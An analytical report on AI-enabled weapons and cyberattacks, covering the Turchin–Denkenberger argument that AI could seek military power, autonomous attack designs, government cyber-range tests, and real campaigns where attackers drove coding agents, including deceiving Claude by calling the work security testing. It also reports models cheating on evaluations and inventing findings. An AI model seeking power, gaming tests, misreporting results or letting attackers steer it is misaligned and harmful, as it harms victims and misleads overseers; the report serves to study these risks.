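AI systems play a growing part in training new models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings. The work also relies on the company's chips, data and staff, which a hostile system working alone would have to find for itself. A government could supply them, so the most likely way for AI to build a new attack model is inside a state programme or a company, with people paying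 for it.

### From a design to a working weapon

A physical weapon usually goes through six steps. Software can contribute to all of them, but it can complete only the first two inside a computer, and even those two rely on measurements from the physical world.

| Step | What software can do | Where it must act through people or machines |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Produce drawings, parts lists and control software | Supplying practical knowledge that nobody has written down |
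| Simulation | Compare many versions of the design | Measuring real materials, so that the simulation is accurate |
| Procurement | Find suppliers, place orders and pay | Selling, checking, delivering and storing the parts |
| Manufacture | Send instructions to computer-controlled machines | Loading, assembling and repairing |
| Testing | Analyse the results | Building prototypes and running them at a test site |
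| Deployment | Navigate and select targets | Transporting, fuelling and launching the weapon |

Physical weapons differ most clearly from cyber weapons in testing. Trying out an exploit costs little, while a physical prototype takes time and money to build, and the test may destroy it.

An AI system could still help someone who already has a workshop. A government or an armed group could take an AI-made design and do the rest itself, which would be directed or delegated use. The undirected case is much harder because the software would need to get everything in the right-hand column done by machines it had taken over, or by people who didn't know the purpose or didn't object to it.

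### Robots, factories and hired hands

Writers on AI risk have suggested that software could get physical work done by taking over existing robots or drones, using automated factories and laboratories, or hiring or deceiving people.

A cyber system that takes over an existing robot doesn't have to manufacture anything. In a related experiment, described in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) ran an AI agent on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot already in production, and had it examine the manufacturer's servers. The agent mapped the robot's outside connections, found security weaknesses and credentials stored on the robot, and tried to connect to two services. The published logs show that one service refused an anonymous connection and the other dropped the link. They show no result for an attempt to use the stored credentials. Mayoral-Vilches says the test did not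 tamper with any systems.

The experiment therefore showed an agent doing reconnaissance and preparing an attack, but not completing a break-in. Mayoral-Vilches nevertheless writes that it proves robots "can be weaponized as active cyber combatants". He works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security firm, and argues that organisations need AI security systems to defend against such robots. The agent started inside the robot and tried to reach computers elsewhere. To gain a physical weapon, a cyber system would have to get into the robot from outside and then control its movements, and the experiment tested neither step.

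Such a break-in is still plausible. Researchers had catalogued more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robots by 2020, and Mayoral-Vilches notes that manufacturers often leave flaws open for years. The main limit is the small number of humanoid robots to take over. When he wrote, even the most successful companies had deployed only a few, in controlled pilot projects. He cites a review that found no major public cyberattack on one. Armed drones would be more useful to an attacker. An AI system that hijacked them would have carried out a cyber operation with physical effects, like Stuxnet, but it wouldn't have designed or built a physical weapon.

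An automated production line has tools and materials for particular products, and people usually have to refit it before it can make something very different. An intruder in the control system could more easily damage the machines, as Stuxnet did, than get them to produce a new weapon. Some automated laboratories run experiments on instructions that customers send over the internet. These laboratories can do more varied work, but staff still supply the materials, and the operators can inspect an order before they run it.

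The remaining option is to get people to do the physical work. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) describes an imagined AI system that emails orders to commercial laboratories and finds one person who can be paid, blackmailed or fooled into assembling what they send back. Language models can help to deceive people. Google found in 2025 that almost every notable AI tool on sale in criminal forums offered help with phishing, which means tricking people with fake messages. But getting someone to build a weapon is harder than getting them to reveal a password, because they need skill and must cooperate for weeks rather than make one mistake. Skilled people are also more likely to recognise what they are making.

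### Does advice from a model make up for missing skill?

If a model could guide an unskilled person through the work, an AI system would not need experts. Hong and colleagues tested part of this idea in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which asked 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

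Those percentages represent four and five people. The models did not measurably help novices finish, but with so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

The result is good evidence that information alone did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. Even completing the tasks would not have brought them close to making a weapon. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and later models may help more. It also tested novices trying to follow advice, so it doesn't show how well an AI system would do if it hired experienced workers and divided the job among them.

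### Why software might seek weapons that nobody ordered

All these routes assume that someone, or something, is trying to get a weapon. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018) that an advanced AI system could end up seeking military power whatever its original goal. Their argument rests on roughly four premises:

1. The system pursues a goal over a long period and can improve itself.
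2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system survives and gains resources, an idea that they take from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.
3. The system has rivals, such as other AI systems or states, that could stop it.
4. Military power, whether in software or in physical form, would help it to defeat those rivals or bargain with them.

If all four hold, even a system with benevolent goals has a reason to arm itself. Turchin and Denkenberger expect this pressure to depend on how many rivals the system has and how fast it improves compared with them. A person could set a harmless goal, and the system could seek weapons as a means to it, so they don't need to assume that software can choose its own ultimate goals, an ability Haataja doubts.

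The strongest objection is that weapons may be useful to a system but still not worth acquiring. Acquiring them takes resources, and people would probably shut down a system they caught doing it, which would defeat its goal. A system with a limited task, such as finishing a piece of work by Friday, would gain almost nothing from military power. Even a system with a larger goal might do better by trading with its rivals or staying useful to them.

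Turchin and Denkenberger could reply that a system is in less danger of being caught as it pulls ahead of everyone else, but it would then also have less to fear from its rivals and so less need of weapons. Their argument is most convincing when several powerful systems are closely matched and none can trust the others. Current systems only partly meet the first premise, since people still supervise the work of improving them.

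The argument is only about motive. If an AI system did come to seek power in this way, it would still need factories to make physical weapons, so cyber weapons would be far easier for it to make.

### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier. The survey ran in three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could see one another's ratings and reasons before revising their own. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra measures against AI risks (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). The average severity of this risk was 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with competition between AI developers. When the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8%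 included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

The survey's definitions separate attacks that people order from those they don't more clearly than its category names do. Saeri and colleagues define "weapons and cyberattacks" as people deliberately using AI as a tool. An AI system that built a weapon without orders would fall under "dangerous capabilities", which covers misuse, accidents and systems acting against human goals. The experts gave the two categories almost the same chance of catastrophe, so they did not rate deliberate attackers as clearly the greater danger.

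These figures are all averages of personal judgements, and they depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The survey's threshold was a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that used much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The weapons and cyberattacks category was among the five AI risks that the companies acknowledged most often, while almost none acknowledged dangerous capabilities. One likely reason is that companies already defend against human hackers, so they can easily fit attackers with better tools into their existing security plans. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

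## How would an attack run without a human operator, and how close are current systems?

After making a weapon, an attacker must still get it to the target, find the right machine once inside, and decide when to use it. By late 2026, AI agents could do much of this alone on simulated company networks that no security team was watching. There is much less evidence that they can go unnoticed or choose an action that achieves a state's goals.

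### The seven stages of an attack

Defenders often describe an intrusion using the *cyber kill chain*, a model from the American arms company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages:

1. *Reconnaissance*: the attacker learns what systems the target runs and who works there.
2. *Weaponisation*: the attacker prepares code to suit the weaknesses found.
3. *Delivery*: the attacker gets the code to the target, for example by email.
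4. *Exploitation*: the code uses a vulnerability and gives the attacker a foothold.
5. *Installation*: the attacker plants software that keeps the access open.
6. *Command and control*: the planted software opens a channel for receiving orders and sending back data.
7. *Actions on objectives*: the attacker steals, disrupts or destroys whatever they came for.

Real intruders repeat steps of an attack, although the model shows them as a single sequence. From the first computer, they explore the network, steal another password or write another exploit, and move to the next one. According to security firms, intruders take about 48 minutes on average to get from the first computer to a second, and about 11 hours to make their first attempt on the system that manages everyone's accounts. They get data out after about three days.

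State campaigns against well-defended targets take far longer. The SolarWinds operation, for example, lasted roughly 9 to 15 months. An agent that can handle a day's work could therefore help a criminal long before it could run an operation like SolarWinds.

### A planner and five helpers

The military AI cyber agent (MAICA) that Dubber and Lazar sketch divides these stages among six modules. The operations module directs the other five: a vulnerability module, a coding module, a scraper that collects and reads information, a network module that connects to other computers, and a social engineering module that writes messages to deceive people. The table follows their example of an attack on another country's election.

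| Stage | What the modules pass to one another |
|---|---|
| Planning, which Dubber and Lazar add | The sponsor gives the operations module the aim. The module decides to attack the country's electoral computer systems in the week before the vote. |
| Reconnaissance | The scraper identifies the electoral commission and the network module maps its internet-facing computers. Both report to the operations module. |
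| Weaponisation | The operations module sends the map to the vulnerability module, which passes likely flaws to the coding module to turn into exploits. |
| Delivery | The operations module tells the network module to send the exploit or log in with a stolen password. If a person has to open something, the social engineering module writes the message. |
| Exploitation | The network module moves deeper and copies documents. The scraper reads them, then sends passwords to the network module and findings to the operations module. |
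| Installation | The operations module picks out the servers that hold the voter registrations, along with their backups. The vulnerability and coding modules build malware to keep access to them. |
| Command and control | The network module links the malware to a group of hijacked computers that it assembled before the attack. |
| Actions on objectives | The scraper follows the news. The operations module chooses the day, and the malware wipes the servers and backups. |

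The sponsor makes one decision and the operations module makes the rest, including the date of the attack, which it works out from the stolen documents. The commission prints its voter rolls a week before polling day, so the module wipes the servers a day earlier, when there is no paper copy to fall back on.

Dubber and Lazar judged this last stage the weakest in 2025. AI agents had solved hacking puzzles for years, but Dubber and Lazar thought success in such narrow, tidy settings was little guide to performance on messy, real networks. In the earlier stages, the system can usually check whether a step worked, for example by trying a password. But the operations module could not find out from the commission's network whether wiping the rolls would wreck the election or just delay it by a fortnight. It would have one try and learn the result only afterwards. Dubber and Lazar pointed to software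 that could draft military plans within minutes, but accepted that a reliable operations module was still only a possibility.

They were more confident about the other six stages, which they thought specialised AI tools could already complete alone or nearly alone. Some of their evidence was weaker than this claim. For exploitation, they cited, among other things, Chinese and Iranian hackers who had asked Google's Gemini for instructions and used the answers in live intrusions, but those hackers were still directing the attacks themselves.

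Dubber and Lazar thought the main job left was to get the separate tools working together. AI developers have since avoided much of that problem by making general-purpose models more capable overall. In the tests described below, a single model with tools did the research, coding and planning. Dubber and Lazar's modules are still a useful list of the jobs involved, even if nobody needs to build them separately.

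Critics might reply that such an agent would be too brittle to work unsupervised, since models still fail in unfamiliar situations and an opponent would feed them false information. Dubber and Lazar answer that software can read a network more easily than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and comes with labels. They add that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although they could not adapt. This example is weak because it shows that crude code can do great harm, not that code can carry out a particular plan. The argument about readable networks is stronger, and tests in 2026 gave it some support.

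### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well agents carry out long attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. AISI says experts built its early ranges by arranging computers, services and flaws into a chain of steps that starts when the attacker already has access to the network, so these ranges don't test delivery. They also give the agent its goal, so they don't test the choice that Dubber and Lazar thought hardest.

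| Date of results | Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
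| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a company network. An agent must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

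A simple calculation shows why long attacks are difficult. If an attack has *n* steps and the agent gets through each with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of finishing = *p*ⁿ

A small improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can produce a large jump in completed attacks. To finish a 32-step attack 30% of the time, an agent would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps. To finish it 60% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at about 98.4%. At that higher rate, it would finish a 100-step attack only about 20% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can often go back and try again.

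The rise from three completed runs to six could easily be luck, since each version had only ten attempts. Cooling Tower gives better evidence of improvement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the attack.

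Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some of them pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it is also worrying, because it means that two rival companies had models with similar skills within weeks of each other.

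### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have a weakness as tests, because their designers built a route to the goal into each. Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building with help from the security company SpecterOps, has no planted route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The test simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research networks. The agent gets no hints and has to obtain an administrator's credential for the research network.

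AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it in every run that wasn't cut short. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

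GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours reported in Engadget's headline and cost about $50.

A set-up error made the test easier than AISI intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside. But the error probably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, unless the older model faced a different set-up.

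The International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had found that models could not run whole attacks alone. That stopped being true in April 2026 on simulated networks without human defenders, at least for attacks that start inside the network. AISI's results don't contradict the finding for networks with a security team on watch, because none of these ranges had one.

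### When someone is watching

An agent's mistakes matter less on a range than on a real network. The early ranges had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off an alert, so an agent lost only some time and computing power when an attempt failed. On a real network, one alert can lead the defenders to close the way in, change the passwords and look for everything else the attacker has touched.

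Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to incidents. AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The models' safeguards against helping with attacks were off too.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, found that better attackers are not necessarily stealthier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges that each test a single skill:

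| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The newer model was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws, but its evasion score barely changed. If that pattern holds outside the test, evasion is another weak stage, in addition to the one Dubber and Lazar thought weakest, because an agent also has to stay hidden until it acts. In their election plan, the malware would have to remain undiscovered on the commission's servers until the chosen day.

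Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This may be consistent with Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened network. There is no standard for how many defences a network needs to count as hardened, and Zero Energy lacked some defences that a careful company would have.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that many live company networks may be less secure than the simulated network, Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Both statements can be true because many companies have no capable security team.

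AISI thinks the Zero Energy results understate what the models can do, and called them "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve the results. This is a good reason to expect more from the same models on the same network, but it doesn't help much in predicting how they would do against defenders, who would make the task harder in ways AISI hasn't measured.

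Models also sometimes pass a test without doing what its designers intended. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score can therefore overstate the skill a test was meant to measure, although an agent that looks for shortcuts could also be more dangerous on a real network.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI sorts its models by the danger their cyber skills could pose, and Critical is the level above High. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol and some earlier models High. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and in September it gave the model that rating. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI sets out roughly as follows:

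- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

The strategy condition comes close to describing Dubber and Lazar's operations module. The zero-day condition describes a model that is excellent at writing exploits but might not be able to plan an attack on an election. Because a model can qualify for the label by meeting either condition, the label alone doesn't show which skill the model has. It also doesn't show that the model can keep its own computing infrastructure running for months, as a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) would have to do.

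The rating is also OpenAI's judgement of its own product. A company has commercial reasons to make a model sound powerful and others to make it sound safe, so it's hard to say which way any bias would run. AISI's tests are useful partly because AISI doesn't sell the models.

### How long a task can a model handle?

Forecasts of when a HACCA might arrive mostly rely on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The hours a model itself spends don't count, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4-hour runs are not a direct measure of its time horizon.

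In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether the two models' results reflect a lasting change of pace or a single jump.

AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure what models can do. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six last eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 100 million on the ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Many of the task lengths are also experts' guesses, because AISI has timed people on only a little over a third of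 the tasks.

METR, a non-profit research group, measures time horizons for software tasks. AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon at 80% success has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Mythos Preview's horizon at 50% success was at least 16 hours, but it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable.

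### When could a HACCA arrive?

One forecast from early 2026 put the arrival of HACCAs at around 2028 to 2030. The forecasters assumed that a HACCA would need a time horizon of one month, or about 192 working hours, at 50% success. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

For software skills, the forecasters began with GPT-5.2, a model released in December 2025 whose horizon METR put at 6 hours 34 minutes, and assumed that the horizon would double every seven months:

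7 × log₂(192 ÷ 6.57) ≈ 34 months

That gives late 2028. For cyber skills, they began with an AISI estimate of 1 hour 20 minutes from around the middle of 2025 and a doubling time of eight months:

8 × log₂(192 ÷ 1.33) ≈ 57 months

That gives spring 2030. They called the result a rough sketch and warned that the trends might not continue.

Both starting points are now old, and both doubling times look too long. But the target may be too low, because a HACCA has to match a team of about ten hackers. Ten people working 160 hours a month for three months put in 4,800 hours, 25 times the forecast's target. The table illustrates how much these choices matter. It starts from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 and is not a prediction.

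| Target | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 8 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (192 hours) | 3.6 | 29 months, to autumn 2028 | 14 months, to mid-2027 |
| Six months of work (1,152 hours) | 6.2 | 49 months, to spring 2030 | 25 months, to spring 2028 |
| Ten people for three months (4,800 hours) | 8.2 | 66 months, to late 2031 | 33 months, to early 2029 |

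The most doubtful step is treating a team's hours as a single long task. Ten people work in parallel, and much of their work would split into shorter jobs for separate agents. If the work divided perfectly, each agent would need to handle only 480 hours, which takes 4.9 doublings and cuts the wait to between 20 and 39 months. Perfect division is unlikely because the agents would have to coordinate, and the tests behind these trends don't measure coordination among many agents.

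Success half the time may not be good enough either. GPT-5.2's horizon fell from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes when METR required 80% success instead of 50%. Closing a gap that size would add between 11 and 23 months. An attacker writing exploits on their own machine can try again after a failure, but one trying to wipe the electoral commission's servers may not get a second attempt if the first alerts the defenders.

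The forecast also uses software and short cyber tasks to represent whole attacks, which require other skills too. METR found that agents' horizons for operating a computer through its screen, as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, though growing at a similar rate. If an attack depended heavily on that skill, the wait would be 21 to 53 months longer. Staying hidden for months could be a worse bottleneck, and Irregular's evasion scores show no sign of rapid progress there. A HACCA would arrive only when all the necessary skills were good enough.

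Even the starting value is uncertain, because METR can't say how far above 16 hours Mythos Preview's time horizon was. The figures also use different success rates, with the four-month doubling time based on results at 80% and the 16 hours on 50%.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. AISI was wrong about Zero Energy, and it cut its estimate of the doubling time by almost half between November 2025 and February 2026. A model reaching the one-month target before 2028 would therefore not be surprising. Reaching that target would not by itself make the model a HACCA, for the reasons above, and it is still quite plausible that no system will meet the full definition until the early 2030s.

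Attackers also need access to the model. The versions AISI tested had their safeguards switched off, and the public can't get those on request. Attackers are more likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. That assumes the gap with closed models stays about the same, and AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its comparison whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

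## What have attackers already handed over to AI agents?

Since 2025, criminals and suspected state hackers have used AI agents against hundreds of real organisations. The models behind these agents were weaker than Astra, and often anyone could buy or download them. A person wanted each attack and chose its goal, but the cases differ in who picked the targets, who worked out the methods and who decided when to strike.

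### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its AI coding assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) explains that the attacker gave the assistant a file containing a cover story, attack methods and rules for ranking victims. Claude then searched for vulnerable systems, helped the attacker break into them and sorted through the stolen data.

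It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much ransom to demand. Dubber and Lazar thought this kind of decision, about what an attack is for, was the hardest for an AI agent. But setting a ransom is much easier than choosing the day to wreck an election, because if the ransom is too high, the victim can haggle and the criminal can lower it.

Anthropic reported a more ambitious campaign that November, after noticing suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), the company blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them. They got Claude to take part by presenting the work as routine security testing.

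Human operators chose the goal and the kinds of organisation to attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing exploit code, collecting passwords and organising stolen data. The operators stepped in only a few times in each attempt.

The percentage may overstate how autonomous the campaign was, because it measures how much of the work AI did, not how much each decision mattered. If an agent runs 200 scans and a person then decides whether to break in, the agent has done nearly all the work, but the attack still depends on the person. Under the definitions used earlier, such a campaign would be delegated most of the time and directed whenever a person had to approve the next step.

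Claude also invented some of its findings, including passwords, so people had to check them. A made-up password is easy to catch because the login fails, although each failed login gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. Catching a false claim about a stolen document's contents takes more work, because someone has to read the document.

Critics faulted Anthropic's report for thin technical evidence, which gave outsiders little way to confirm who the attackers were or how much damage they did. Anthropic was much better placed to know what Claude had done, because it could see how the attackers used it. It also had reasons to publicise the case, which made Claude look capable and supported the company's argument that defenders need the same abilities. The broad outline is still believable, partly because other researchers later found attackers working in much the same way.

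OALABS, a group of security researchers, recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server where an attacker had been running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker had breached 14 companies. In many of the sessions, the attacker typed only vague requests, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude researched the companies' exposed services, looked for possible flaws, wrote exploit code and checked whether it had got in.

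These records are better evidence than a company's summary because they preserve what the attacker asked for. They also show an agent supplying skill its user seems to have lacked. The state group Anthropic described, by contrast, could presumably have spied by hand, only more slowly. In the laboratory trial described earlier, language models did not measurably help novices finish the work. One likely reason is that a novice in a laboratory has to carry out the model's advice, while a hacking agent does the work itself.

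Attackers targeted government systems again in July 2026, using AI agents in an operation against Taiwan, according to the security company Dream. Stolen government files could be useful to a rival state or to a thief who wants to sell them, so the choice of victim is weak evidence of who the attackers were.

Symantec, another security company, caught an attacker's agent in a honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract intruders. The company's researchers recovered the agent's instructions, but the agent did not carry out the attack there. The capture is therefore good evidence of what the operator wanted the agent to do, but it provides little evidence of whether the agent could have done it.

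### A hundred websites for $5,000

The best evidence of what agents can do for one person comes from a Reuters investigation published in October 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found that hackers had left about two dozen copies of a program called Cairn open to the internet, which let him watch them at work. Cairn is an open-source platform for solving problems with AI agents. Kumari explains in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the agents observe their surroundings, assess what they know, decide what to do next and do it.

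The most active user was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began on 25 September. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters account carried by NDTV, describes attacks on online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, roughly two or three English sentences, and left the rest to the agents. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100.

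In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application. They searched for related systems, found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had exploited a subtle flaw in it. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said this was not the work of an amateur.

He estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens. The rest of the arithmetic is simple:

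success rate = 100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8%

cost per site tried = $5,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ $4.20

cost per breach = $5,000 ÷ 100 = $50

An 8% success rate is good enough for an attacker who pays about $4 per attempt and can make hundreds at once. It also seems to be typical. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, citing the business site Quartz, puts the usual success rate of the AI hacking tools that NorForge follows at about 10%.

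The agents were not especially quick, typically taking around 23 hours to break into a site. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* gives this as the average for all sites, whether or not the agents got in. If failed attempts did take as long as successful ones, the whole campaign came to about 27,600 hours of work, at 18 cents an hour. The hacker finished it in less than a month, so the agents must have been working on nearly 40 sites at a time.

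Fagerland estimated the $50 bill from the tokens used and did not see an invoice. His estimate excludes the hacker's time and any rented servers. If the hacker used a stolen account, they would have paid less, or nothing. Help Net Security reports that criminals resell stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

It's also unclear what the hacker got for the money. TechRadar says the hacker appeared to want lasting access to shopping and payment systems, but Reuters could not establish how much data left the victims' networks. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the intruder had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere, the farm equipment maker, said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. If only one breach in ten led to something the hacker could sell, each useful breach would have cost $500. That would still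 be cheap if the hacker found usable card details. Another Cairn user whom Fagerland watched did steal a large number of credit card records.

Reuters reporters went through the hacker's Cairn activity themselves, so they did not have to rely on Fagerland for the victims' names. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and the engine manufacturer Cummins said it was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Most of the others did not reply. Agents sometimes report successes they haven't had, so the true total could be lower than 100. If half the breaches were not real, the cost of each real one would rise to $100, which would hardly change the economics of the attacks.

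### exploit_agent

In a quarterly report published on 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system that both makes a weapon and uses it. This is the multi-agent system, mentioned earlier, that Google's analysts found on an attacker's exposed server and call exploit_agent.

exploit_agent takes advantage of the fact that a patch gives away information about the flaw it fixes. When a software maker releases one, anyone with both versions of the program can compare them and see what changed. The system does this continuously for popular web applications. Its models infer which flaw the maker has fixed and draft an exploit for it, and the system then runs the exploit without asking anyone for approval. The attack can work only on sites that haven't installed the patch yet.

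The models tested earlier in the year were already capable of each of these steps. Mythos Preview, for example, had written exploits from a patch and a flaw's public identifier. But in those tests people supplied the patch and kept the result in a laboratory, while exploit_agent's operator set the system up to collect new patches and launch the exploits by itself. The system belongs in the bottom row of the earlier grid, under delegated use, because an AI system designs the exploit alone and a person has set the goal. PROMPTSTEAL belongs there too, although its model contributed much less.

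Google's analysts also found data stolen from victims on the server, along with scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and planting software that keeps a hacked web server under the attacker's control. One script removed similar software left by rival attackers. Comments in the files were in Russian. One described the place for the keys that connect the system to its AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot".

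Google took the Russian comments as a sign of a Russian-speaking developer or operator, and the victims' data as a sign of interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Neither inference is certain. Anyone can copy a program written by a Russian speaker, or add Russian comments to mislead investigators. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that Google did not name a group or state. The word "pilot" may mean that the operator was still testing the system.

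The code on the server is strong evidence that someone built a system to go from a patch to an attack with nobody approving the steps, and the stolen data is strong evidence that whoever used the server had real victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not explicitly establish that an exploit written by the system was responsible for the theft. The attacker could have got in with the password-guessing scripts on the same server, or with an exploit that a person wrote.

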